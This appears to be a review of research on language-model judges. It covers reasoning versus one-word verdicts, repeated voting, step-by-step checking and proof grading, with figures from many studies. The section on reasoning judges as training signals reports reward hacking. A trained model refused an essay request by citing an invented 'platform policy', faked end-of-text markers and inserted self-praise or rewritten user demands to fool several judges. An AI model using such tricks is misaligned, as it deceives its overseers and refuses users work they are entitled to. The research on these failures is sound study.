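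Safety was also the category where a rubric, a simpler method, worked better than thinking. The 4-billion-parameter judge reached 95.3% accuracy with a rubric and 87.7% with thinking, and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge reached 84.5% and 71.7%. For the smallest model, however, the rubric lowered accuracy to 44.0%. The rubrics defined a proper refusal and marked down refusals of harmless requests, as well as responses that hedged while still giving harmful details. These rules are policy choices, and a judge that hasn't been given them can't deduce them by thinking harder.

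Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to distractions. When Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one response, the verdict stayed the same in 91.8% of cases with thinking and 86.6% without. When another model padded the worse response with extra words, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%. The main exception was on Chat Hard, where thinking made the verdict slightly less stable when the prompt included a claim about who had written a response, such as ChatGPT or a human expert.

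### When a one-word verdict does as well

The best evidence against long reasoning comes from SLMJury, by Laddha and colleagues, which tested 16 small judges. Three of them always reason, so SLMJury compared short and long answers only for the other 13. Each judge made 64,824 judgments with 10 tokens for a one-word verdict, and as many again reasoning step by step with up to 8,192 tokens. The one-word verdict was more accurate on maths for 8 of the 13 judges, but on general tasks reasoning was more accurate for 8 of them.

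The table shows how many percentage points reasoning added or removed for six of the judges. The first three datasets contain maths problems. The others test completing a text plausibly (HellaSwag), identifying what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), and truthfully answering questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Judge | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | MATH | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
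|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +43.4 | +27.9 | +15.8 | +14.4 | +21.9 | +12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.4 | −6.2 | −1.1 | +2.8 | +23.1 | +9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.5 | −2.7 | −2.3 | +20.3 | +21.0 | +24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.1 | −3.8 | −1.7 | −2.2 | −16.1 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | −2.4 | −4.7 | −0.7 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | −0.9 | −6.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.5 |

Laddha and colleagues attribute the split to the type of task, not the judge's ability, but their results suggest that ability matters too. On maths, reasoning helped five judges, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and hurt eight, all with 3 billion or more. For the better judges, most of the loss came from GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. On MATH, the hardest of the three datasets for most judges, reasoning lowered the scores of Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B by less than a point.

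Short verdicts do so well mainly because the prompt includes the correct result and, for the maths problems, a worked solution where one exists. Long reasoning can't add much to a simple comparison of answers, and it creates opportunities for mistakes. When Qwen2.5 3B reasoned at length, for example, it tended to follow the student's plausible steps and then accept a wrong final answer.

Two features of the study's design also favour short verdicts. The short prompt told judges to look only at the final answer, so the two settings differ in their instructions as well as in length. The correct label also depends only on the final answer, and checking each step is a separate task. If a judge rejects a solution because it has a false step, the study counts this as an error when the final answer is right. Such solutions are common in harder maths, as the ProcessBench figures showed.

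In Jayarao and colleagues' results, giving a 4-billion-parameter judge a reference answer from Claude produced 45% of the gain that thinking did on Reasoning, and 55% on Chat Hard. These rough figures suggest that much of what a reasoning judge does is produce the kind of reference that Laddha and colleagues supplied. Laddha and colleagues left judging without a reference for later work, so their results don't contradict the large gains on maths in the other studies.

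The judges had the correct answer on general tasks too, so having it doesn't explain why reasoning helped there. Laddha and colleagues suggest that working out what a pronoun refers to takes several steps, but a judge that has the answer doesn't need to work it out. The answer labels may be the cause instead. WinoGrande labels its options 1 and 2, and the scoring program had to convert these to letters before comparing answers. A judge limited to ten tokens may fail to match a "2" with a "B", while a judge that reasons can work out that they are the same option. Reasoning also tended to help the Qwen models and not the others, which suggests that the effect depends on the models as much as on the task.

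Some of the remaining errors may come from the scoring program, which marks a solution wrong if it can't find a final answer in the text. Judges that correctly accepted such solutions would have lost points. On HellaSwag, six of the strongest judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with reasoning, and it is strange that none of them scored higher when they knew the answer.

Longer reasoning made some judges easier to sway, in contrast to what Jayarao and colleagues found. When the prompt told Phi-4-mini to be strict, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% with reasoning, but only from 88.2% to 86.9% with short verdicts. This is probably because a judge that is told to be strict and reasons for thousands of tokens will find something to object to. Qwen3 14B's accuracy changed by less than half a point in either setting.

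The evidence is mixed for judges that rate quality on a scale from 1 to 5. On 80 MT-Bench conversations, Phi-4-Reasoning's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of two large models, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary Phi-4. On 1,600 summaries, the ordinary Phi-4 correlated slightly better with human scores, at 0.52 to 0.48. The human scores deserve more weight, because agreement with large models may partly show that reasoning models rate things alike.

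### Reasoning judges as training signals

All of these tests use a fixed set of responses. When a judge supplies the reward in training, the model it grades keeps changing to earn higher scores, and may find weaknesses in the judge that no fixed test covers. Developers call it reward hacking when the model exploits such weaknesses to raise its score instead of writing better answers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning judges resist it better.

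Their experiment had three stages:

1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning at high effort, scored responses to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. The researchers treated its scores as the truth.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce the scores. Some gave a number directly. Others first imitated the large judge's written reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that shrank with the square of the error.
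3. Each small judge then trained three other models, which tried to earn high scores from it on about 117,000 new requests. The large judge independently scored the results on 1,000 requests held back for testing.

The first two stages give a clean measure of reasoning effort. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge, on low-, medium- and high-effort reasoning by GPT-OSS-120B. They measured agreement with the large judge by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but treats near misses more leniently. The table gives alpha multiplied by 100, along with what happened when each judge trained other models:

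| Small judge | Average reasoning | Agreement | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | none | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, direct score with rubrics | none | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, low effort | 43 tokens | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort |
| 8B, high effort | 982 tokens | 89.3 | Large judge's scores kept rising |

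More reasoning effort brought closer agreement with the ground-truth scores, but the comparison favors high effort because those scores came from high-effort reasoning. The low-effort judge also had about a quarter fewer training examples.

A judge's agreement with the large judge hardly predicts its results in training. When GPT-OSS-120B wrote rubrics for each request, a judge that never reasoned agreed with the large judge slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did. But the models it trained learned to exploit it, earning almost full marks from it while their scores from the large judge fell. Using larger non-reasoning judges only delayed this.

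With the high-effort reasoning judges, the large judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. After this success by their chosen measure, Liu and colleagues read the responses.

A user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The trained Llama model refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade writing essays. It then printed a marker to suggest that the response had ended. Below that, it added a note praising the refusal as correct and well explained, followed by an invented policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of the model's responses and found the same strategy throughout.

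The trick also worked on judges other than the one used to train the model. GPT-OSS-120B gave such responses high scores even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn against them. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored only 39.1%.

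A second experiment, which used a judge that compared responses in pairs, closed that gap. The new Llama model scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Its responses contained false end-of-text markers and a rewritten version of the user's request, with extra demands that only its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these demands as the user's and marked the other response down for ignoring them.

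The reasoning judges may have learned the large judge's standards so closely that they copied its blind spots, so a model that fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. Some of the other results fit this reading. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the models trained with those judges went back to tricks that the large judge caught. So the judge had to reason like the model that did the final scoring, not just reason at length.

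This is a problem for panels too. The same trick fooled a small Qwen3 judge, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, which come from two companies and differ greatly in size, so a majority vote among them would have approved it. The study has limits. It used one model's scores to measure quality throughout, and the models trained from Qwen did worse on Arena-Hard than the one trained from Llama.

Reasoning judges can still be useful in training when there is an independent check. *Reward Reasoning Model* used its 32-billion-parameter judge to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions without an answer key. For each question, the model wrote eight responses, the judge compared each with four others, and the rewards came from a chess-style rating based on wins and losses. The model's accuracy on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, rose steadily during training. Both tests have fixed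 answers, so the model could not have raised its scores by inventing a policy.

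## Repeated votes from the same judge

Self-consistency, the majority vote over several runs of one judge, is the simplest form of horizontal scaling. It needs only one model and one prompt, and the judge can run in parallel, so several verdicts take about as long as one. But because every vote comes from the same judge, voting can correct only some kinds of mistakes.

### What changes from run to run

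A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then usually picks one at random, favouring more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, two runs of the same judge can start with different words and end up applying different criteria or doing a calculation differently.

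Suppose a judge has to check the total on a long invoice and makes a random addition error in one run out of five. The majority of three runs is then right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single run. But if the judge has the tax rate wrong, it will reach the same wrong total in nearly every run, so more votes won't help. Voting also won't correct a preference for whichever response comes first, unless the order changes between runs.

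The same applies to numerical scores. As in a panel, averaging reduces only the part of the error that varies from one score to the next. A team can measure this noise without labels by running the judge again, but it can find the judge's stable error only by comparing the scores with correct ones.

Majority voting is of little use for a judge that answers with one word. As votes accumulate, the majority settles on the judge's most likely verdict, which a single run at temperature 0 gives directly. Voting can help more when the judge reasons before answering, because it combines many lines of reasoning, while a run at temperature 0 follows only one.

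### Averages and ties

Averaging scores preserves information that a majority vote discards. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, illustrate this with a judge that scores two short stories from 1 to 5. The judge's most likely score is 5 for both stories, so they tie under a majority vote. But it gives more probability to lower scores for the second story, so the first averages 3.84 and the second 3.31.

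A majority vote over many runs would end in the same tie, while the average over many runs would approach 3.84 and 3.31. If the judge gives its score at once, there is a shortcut. The probabilities for the tokens 1 to 5 already contain the whole distribution, so one run is enough to calculate the average:

mean score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 5 × P(5)

Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using pairs of responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench in which the better response was known. Taking the mean was more accurate than taking the most likely score or verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored each RewardBench response separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without giving an explanation, taking the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

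Nearly all of this gain came from ties, which earn half a point. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better response 69% of the time. That is 19 points more than the half credit for a tie. Over 35% of the pairs, it adds 6.7 points of the total 7.1-point gain.

Asking for a brief explanation before the score (chain-of-thought prompting) removed much of the advantage. With scores rescaled to 0–1, this reduced the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039 and of Llama's from 0.101 to 0.060. Once a judge has written, for example, that a response is clear but skips a step, it gives most of the probability to the score that fits that sentence. The other explanations it could have written, and the scores they would have led to, no longer affect the result.

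Dropping the explanation raised the four judges' average accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 points when using the mean score and by 1.4 points when using the most likely score. GPT-4o's accuracy with the mean score barely changed, from 87.4% with an explanation to 88.0% without. The smaller judges were generally more accurate with an explanation when they had to pick the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. Llama's accuracy on that task fell from 74.2% to 68.6% without it.

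The large gains from long reasoning in other studies came from models that had learned to reason at length. The judges here wrote a short comment, so these results don't contradict those gains. Averaging over many different explanations might restore the lost spread, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that.

Probabilities also help when a judge's verdict changes after the responses swap places. If it narrowly prefers response A in one order and strongly prefers B in the other, counting the two verdicts gives a tie, while averaging the probabilities favours B. When Llama could answer "A", "B" or "tie", averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

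### Eight votes from GPT-5.4

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) tested repeated scoring on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Lail works for Composo AI, an evaluation company. The judge wrote a short explanation of each response and scored it from 1 to 10, with the model's built-in reasoning switched off. For each question, the correct response had to get a higher average score than the three others, and a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

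| Judge | One vote | Two votes | Three votes | Five votes | Eight votes | Cost of eight votes (one GPT-5.4 vote = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight votes cost less than eight times as much as one because the provider charges for the input only once. Eight votes from mini beat one vote from the full model by 7.5 points at 1.2 times the cost, and eight votes from nano nearly matched that single vote at less than half the cost. Three votes were enough for about two-thirds of the full model's gain.

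The tie rule probably exaggerates the benefit. In about 1,730 questions, GPT-5.4 had 353 ties with one vote and 77 with eight. The accuracy figures imply that its correct choices rose from about 1,240 to 1,410, but its wrong choices also rose, from about 136 to 243. If every tie had been between the correct response and one other, and a coin toss had settled each one, the scores would have been 81.9% with one vote and 83.7% with eight, a gain of less than 2 points. A coin toss would pick the correct response less often in other kinds of tie, so the true benefit is probably between 2 points and the reported 9.8. Jayarao and colleagues' judge, which picked a winner and so had no scores to tie, gained at most 1.6 points from three votes.

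Adding votes also did not remove stable differences between the models. Mini chose the same winner as the full model on 65.1% of the questions with one vote, 77.5% with five, and 78.7% with eight. Even with more votes, the two models would probably still disagree on about a fifth of the questions.

Repeated votes helped more when the judge's output was more random. Eight votes added 9.8 points at temperature 1 but 4.6 at temperature 0, and a single vote was not noticeably worse at the higher temperature. Averaging still helped at temperature 0 because the model's output varied slightly from run to run, which Lail attributes to small rounding differences in the hardware.

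Lail improved accuracy much more cheaply by adding a sentence of instruction for each category of question, such as one telling the judge to check whether the mathematical steps were correct. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points with one vote, at 1.1 times the cost, and by 2.1 points with eight votes, to 83.6%. With the extra sentence, eight votes from mini reached 81.5%, the same as eight votes from the full model without it, at about a quarter of the cost. The method requires knowing each question's category.

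### A judge that writes its own criteria

Repeated votes should help more if the judge looks at an item differently each time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained such a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, from Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. It works as follows:

1. The judge reads the request and the responses, in random order, and writes criteria that suit them.
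2. It criticises each response by those criteria and scores it from 1 to 10.
3. The same model does this several times in parallel, writing new criteria each time.
4. A program adds up each response's scores, and the highest total wins.

Suppose two responses give advice on treating a minor burn. One run might focus on clarity and score them 7 and 7, another on medical safety and score them 8 and 5, and a third on tone and score them 6 and 7. The first response wins by 21 to 19. Adding the scores means that a criterion missing from one run can still affect the result through another. With 32 runs, the totals range from 32 to 320, so ties are much rarer than on a ten-point scale.

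Models don't necessarily write good criteria without training. On the Chat Hard part of RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without criteria, 75.9% with criteria it wrote itself, and 77.8% when the researchers kept only the criteria that had led to correct scores. For the untrained Gemma, the figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. The filtered results overstate what is possible in practice, because the filter required knowing the right answers.

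Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge in two stages. It first learned from examples of successful judgments, excluding items the model had got right on every attempt, since those were too easy to teach it much. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for giving the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. They also trained a second model of the same size to predict whether a DeepSeek-GRM judgment was correct. Only the judgments this second model rates highest count towards the total.

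The table shows accuracy on four test sets. PPE has one part based on human preferences and another based on answers that a program can check. RMB covers general requests. The filtered version keeps 16 of the 32 judgments.

| Method | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at temperature 0 | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% |
| 32 votes | 88.5% | 65.3% | 60.4% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
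| 32 votes, filtered | 90.4% | 67.2% | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |

With eight votes, the overall score was 70.6%, or 72.0% with the filter. (The four unfiltered scores for 32 votes average 70.8%, slightly less than the paper's overall figure.)

Liu and colleagues report that voting adds 2.7 points with eight votes and 3.1 with 32, compared with a single random run, which scored 67.9%. But a single run at temperature 0 costs the same and scored 69.9%, so a team that switches from it to voting would gain only 0.7 or 1.1 points. These gains are much smaller than Lail's, perhaps partly because Liu and colleagues broke ties at random instead of counting them as mistakes.

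Most of the improvement came from the filter. Eight filtered votes beat 32 unfiltered ones, and using only the highest-rated of 32 judgments gave 71.5%, which also beat adding up all 32. The filter is a second model, trained on labelled examples to identify which judgments to trust, so its contribution shouldn't count as a benefit of voting. On answers that a program can check, voting alone added 0.6 points, and the filter added another 2.8.

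Training made repeated votes more valuable. Compared with a single random run, eight votes added 0.6 points for an ordinary judge built on the same Gemma model, 1.5 for DeepSeek-GRM after its first stage of training, and 2.7 after reinforcement learning. CLoud, a judge that writes a critique and then produces a numerical score, gained only 0.3 points. Its critiques changed a lot between runs, but its scores hardly did, so averaging them made little difference.

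### More votes or a larger model

Liu and colleagues also compared adding votes with using a larger model, but only on RewardBench. They trained larger models to judge and found that 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge did about as well as one run of a 671-billion-parameter model. With the filter, eight votes did better than any of the larger models. This supports horizontal scaling, since repeated votes made up for a 25-fold difference in size.

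It doesn't show that voting takes less computation, however. The larger model, DeepSeek-V3, has a mixture-of-experts design and uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If the judgments are equally long, 32 runs of the smaller model take about 23 times as much computation as one run of the larger one. Eight runs take about six times as much, not counting the filter. The smaller model does need far less memory, which could make it the better choice for a team with limited hardware.

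Liu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, on 300 RewardBench items. It did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge from their first training stage, which they took as a sign that long reasoning adds little to general judging. But R1 had no special training as a judge. The 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model, which was trained to judge, scored 91.2% on RewardBench, slightly above DeepSeek-GRM's 90.4% with 32 filtered votes. The two judges started from different models, so the comparison is rough.

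### Votes compared with thinking

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of thinking and voting on the same two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6. Their benchmark contains 842 instructions with several requirements each. For example, a user might ask for a product description of at most 80 words, in a formal tone, with no mention of the price. The judge ranks about seven responses to each instruction by how well they meet the requirements.

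The judges did this in two ways. With a checklist, they decided whether a response met each requirement, and its score was the share of requirements it met. In the comparison task, they picked the better response in every pair without a checklist, and the wins determined the ranking. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judge's ranking and one based on human annotations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

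| Method | Qwen3, checklist | Qwen3, comparison | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off, one vote | 0.253 | 0.106 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Thinking on, one vote | 0.285 | 0.129 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Three votes | 0.298 | 0.147 | 0.460 | 0.297 |
| Five votes | 0.296 | 0.165 | 0.484 | 0.302 |
| Seven votes | 0.298 | 0.163 | 0.484 | 0.304 |
| Nine votes | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.480 | 0.293 |

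With the checklist, thinking helped more than extra votes. It added 0.138 to GLM's score, while extra votes added at most 0.062. In the comparison task, extra votes helped more, adding up to 0.034 for GLM and 0.036 for Qwen, compared with 0.017 and 0.023 for thinking. This may be because comparing whole responses means weighing several requirements at once, so the verdict could vary more from run to run.

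The gains from voting levelled off at five to seven votes and shrank slightly at nine. The drop is small enough to be chance, although a mix of easy and hard items would produce the same pattern. These gains are on top of the thinking baseline, so the results don't show whether several quick votes could replace thinking. They also don't compare voting and thinking at equal compute, since nine votes take nine times as many judgments.

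A stronger model helped more than either method. With one judgment each, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 0.519 with the checklist and 0.456 in the comparison task, while GLM's best results with voting were 0.484 and 0.304. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609 with the checklist, well below the human score of 0.755.

### Evidence from problem solving

Researchers have also studied whether a model that solves problems should spend its tokens on one long attempt or several parallel ones, with conflicting results.

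In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) provide evidence that longer attempts help. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for as many tokens as the prompt specified. On maths problems, each doubling of the reasoning length raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The pattern was weaker on MMLU, a set of knowledge questions.

The method used to control how long a model reasons also affects its score. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1, an earlier method. S1 cuts the model off at the token limit, often partway through its reasoning, and inserts the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop early.

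*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared sequential and parallel approaches on 456 hard programming problems. In the sequential version, a 36-billion-parameter model wrote a program, checked it, and revised it in response to criticism, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, it wrote up to 16 separate programs and chose among them by checking each one. At about 160,000 tokens per problem, the sequential version solved about 49% and the parallel version about 45%. The sequential version levelled off near 55%. Combining the two reached 61%, but used 7.6 million tokens per problem.

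By contrast, *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) finds that a majority vote over several parallel attempts does better than one prolonged attempt with the same budget.

A longer attempt means something different in each study. L1 learned to use the length it was given. In *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, prompts such as "Wait" make a model continue when it would have stopped, and it may then abandon a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' sequential version is a series of revisions rather than one long chain of reasoning. Each revision responds to a specific criticism, and eight separate verdicts determine whether another round is necessary.

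The parallel methods also differ. Software can count votes for a numerical answer, but two correct programs rarely look the same, so Zhang and colleagues had to rely on the model's own checks to choose one.

These results may not carry over to judging, partly because a judge has fewer possible answers. Wrong votes on a maths problem can be split among different answers, but when a judge chooses between two responses, all its wrong votes go to the same one. This makes voting riskier on hard items.

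Revision may also help judges less than solvers, because a solver can improve a program each round, while a judge can only confirm or reverse a verdict. A judge often reads a long response and writes a short verdict, so extra votes cost less than the first when the provider charges for the input only once, as in Lail's study. A solver usually reads a short problem and writes a long solution, so each extra attempt costs nearly as much as the first.

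One part of the programming study does concern judging. Zhang and colleagues had an earlier version of the model write eight programs per problem, without revision, and varied the number of verdicts on each program. Choosing by one verdict per program solved about 43% of the problems, and choosing by eight solved about 48%. A perfect judge would have solved 54%, the share of problems for which at least one of the eight programs was correct. The extra verdicts recovered about 5 of the 11 percentage points between a single verdict and a perfect judge, probably in part by breaking ties between programs that had all passed a single check. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the judge's limited ability to recognise a correct program, not the number of verdicts.

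## Judging proofs, multi-step solutions and agent runs

A judge that overlooks one false step in a proof will pass an invalid proof, even if it checked every other step correctly, whereas overlooking one weakness in an essay only makes the score slightly too high. Longer work has more steps where a judge can miss an error. Several judges may also miss the same error because it looks plausible to all of them, and their agreement then makes the wrong verdict look reliable.

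### A flaw that a whole panel can miss

Suppose a problem asks for the smallest value of (x + 1/y)(y + 4/x), where x and y are positive. A chatbot answers 8, with this derivation:

1. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so x + 1/y ≥ 2√(x/y).
2. By the same rule, y + 4/x ≥ 4√(y/x).
3. Multiplying the two inequalities shows that the expression is at least 8.
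4. The smallest value is therefore 8.

The first three steps are correct. The fourth is wrong because the expression never reaches 8. The two sides of the first inequality are equal only when xy = 1, and those of the second only when xy = 4, so both equalities can't hold at once. Multiplying out the brackets gives xy + 4/(xy) + 5, whose smallest value is 9, at xy = 2.

Three quick judges might each recognise the standard inequality, confirm the algebra and pass the solution, so the panel accepts it unanimously. A judge that has to decide only whether step 4 follows from the earlier steps is more likely to check whether any x and y make the expression equal 8. If it does, it will find the contradiction. This method still depends on the judge having learned that a lower bound isn't always a minimum, so it can't make up for missing knowledge.

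### Checking each step

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared step-by-step checking with repeated votes on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the earliest wrong step in a maths solution. To check a step, the judge reads the problem and the solution up to that point, reasons about the step, and answers 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. The first step given a 0 is taken as the judge's answer.

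The solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so checking every step takes about as many calls as judging the whole solution eight times and taking the majority verdict. The table shows F1 scores for four open reasoning models. The two R1-Distill models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the QwQ models come from Alibaba.

| Judge | Whole solution, once | Whole solution, eight votes | Each step, once | Each step, eight votes |
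|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Checking each step beat eight votes on the whole solution for all four models, but by only 0.8 points for R1-Distill 32B and at most 3.9 for any model. The comparison holds the number of calls equal but not the number of tokens the judges wrote, so the two methods may have used different amounts of compute.

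The advantage of step checking over voting depended on how hard the problems were. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, step checking led by 2.3 to 8.5 points. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, voting did better for two of the four models, including QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 88.0 with voting and 81.7 with step checking.

False alarms may be part of the reason. If a judge wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps at random, it will reject 34% of flawless eight-step solutions (1 − 0.95⁸). On easy problems, where there are fewer subtle errors to find, false alarms could outweigh the extra errors caught.

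Voting on each step can remove random false alarms. With three independent votes per step, the chance of wrongly objecting to a step falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the judge rejects only about 6% of flawless solutions. This would explain why step-by-step checking and voting work well together. Eight votes per step scored 2.7 to 8.9 points higher than a single check of each step, but this takes about 60 calls per solution.

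The choice of model mattered more than step checks and votes. When each model read a solution once, R1-Distill 32B scored 75.5 and an ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters scored 61.2. That 14-point gap is almost twice what R1-Distill 32B gained from step checks and votes combined. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 when judging whole solutions, higher than any judge in the table that made 60 calls.

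Step checking also helped models that weren't trained to reason at length. It raised the score of the ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 45.0 to 60.0, close to what the 72-billion-parameter version scored on whole solutions.

A developer who has enough labelled examples can get similar results with much less compute. Process reward models learn from solutions with a label on each step, and score steps without writing any reasoning. One such 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5, almost the same as R1-Distill 7B with eight votes on every step.

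### Choosing among candidate solutions

Finding the first error is useful for feedback and training, but many developers use a judge to pick the best of several answers. They can spend money on generating more answers or on judging fewer answers more carefully.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* tests this trade-off with three models that answered questions from seven benchmarks in maths, code and science. A single answer was right 38.2% of the time on average. The reasoning judges chose among 8 answers to each question, while the direct judges, which score answers without reasoning, chose among up to 64. The researchers set these numbers to make total computation comparable.

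| Judge | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge of whole answers, 27B | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Direct judge of steps, 72B | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| R1-Distill 32B, each step | 50.3% | not tested |
| R1-Distill 32B, whole answer | 51.1% | not tested |
| R1-Distill 32B, both | 52.0% | not tested |

Careful judging of 8 answers did slightly better than direct judging of 64. The paper's introduction gives a margin of 4.3% to 6.6% over direct judges, but the lead over the strongest direct judge was 1.4 points.

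More candidates can make the result worse, because a flawed judge has more chances to pick a convincing wrong answer. One direct judge with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 40.2% of the time from two candidates but only 35.5% of the time from 64, which is worse than taking a single answer without a judge.

Step checking lost its advantage here. Reasoning once about the whole answer scored 51.1%, compared with 50.3% for checking each step, and needed about a tenth as many judging calls because the answers had about ten steps each. The step checker rarely accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected more answers with correct final results. ProcessBench counts an answer with a harmless mistake partway through as a failure, while this test counts it as a success. The best method therefore depends on whether the developer needs sound reasoning or only a correct result.

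The combined method also worked outside maths and code. On questions in economics, engineering and law, it chose correctly 58.3% of the time from 8 answers, compared with 55.1% from 64 answers for the best direct judge. It did worse than direct judges on one model's answers to the law questions.

### Grading olympiad proofs

A full proof is harder to judge than a solution with a numerical answer, because the question already states the result and only the argument counts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* used 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems. Human experts had graded each attempt from 0 to 7. The AI judges saw the problem, a reference solution and the attempt, and could give 0, 1, 6 or 7. A grade of 6 or more counted as a pass.

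The panel consisted of three cheap open models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. They were chosen partly because Gemma graded too generously and DeepSeek too strictly, so their biases might cancel. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the experts on whether to pass or fail 200 proofs that weren't used to choose the panel.

| Judge | Agreement | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
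| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Majority of the three cheap models | 85.5% | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 84.0% | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | nothing |

The sample is too small to rank the leading judges, and GPT-OSS's score was the best of four runs that averaged 85.1%. The price difference is much clearer, since Claude Opus cost about 100 times as much as GPT-OSS.

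Gemini wrote about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof by default and 10,400 at the high setting, which quadrupled the price. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out and agreement stayed at 84.0%. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. At minimal effort, it did only about 3.5 points better than if it had given every proof a failing grade. Gemini may already have done as much reasoning as it could use at its default setting.

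The study also compares the panel with its best member on several sets of proofs. The 600 held-out proofs are part of the full 1,000, and ProofBench is a separate set of 435.

| Test set | Best single judge | Majority of three | All three must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 proofs | GPT-OSS, 87.5% | 85.5% | 89.5% |
| All 1,000 proofs | DeepSeek, 87.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
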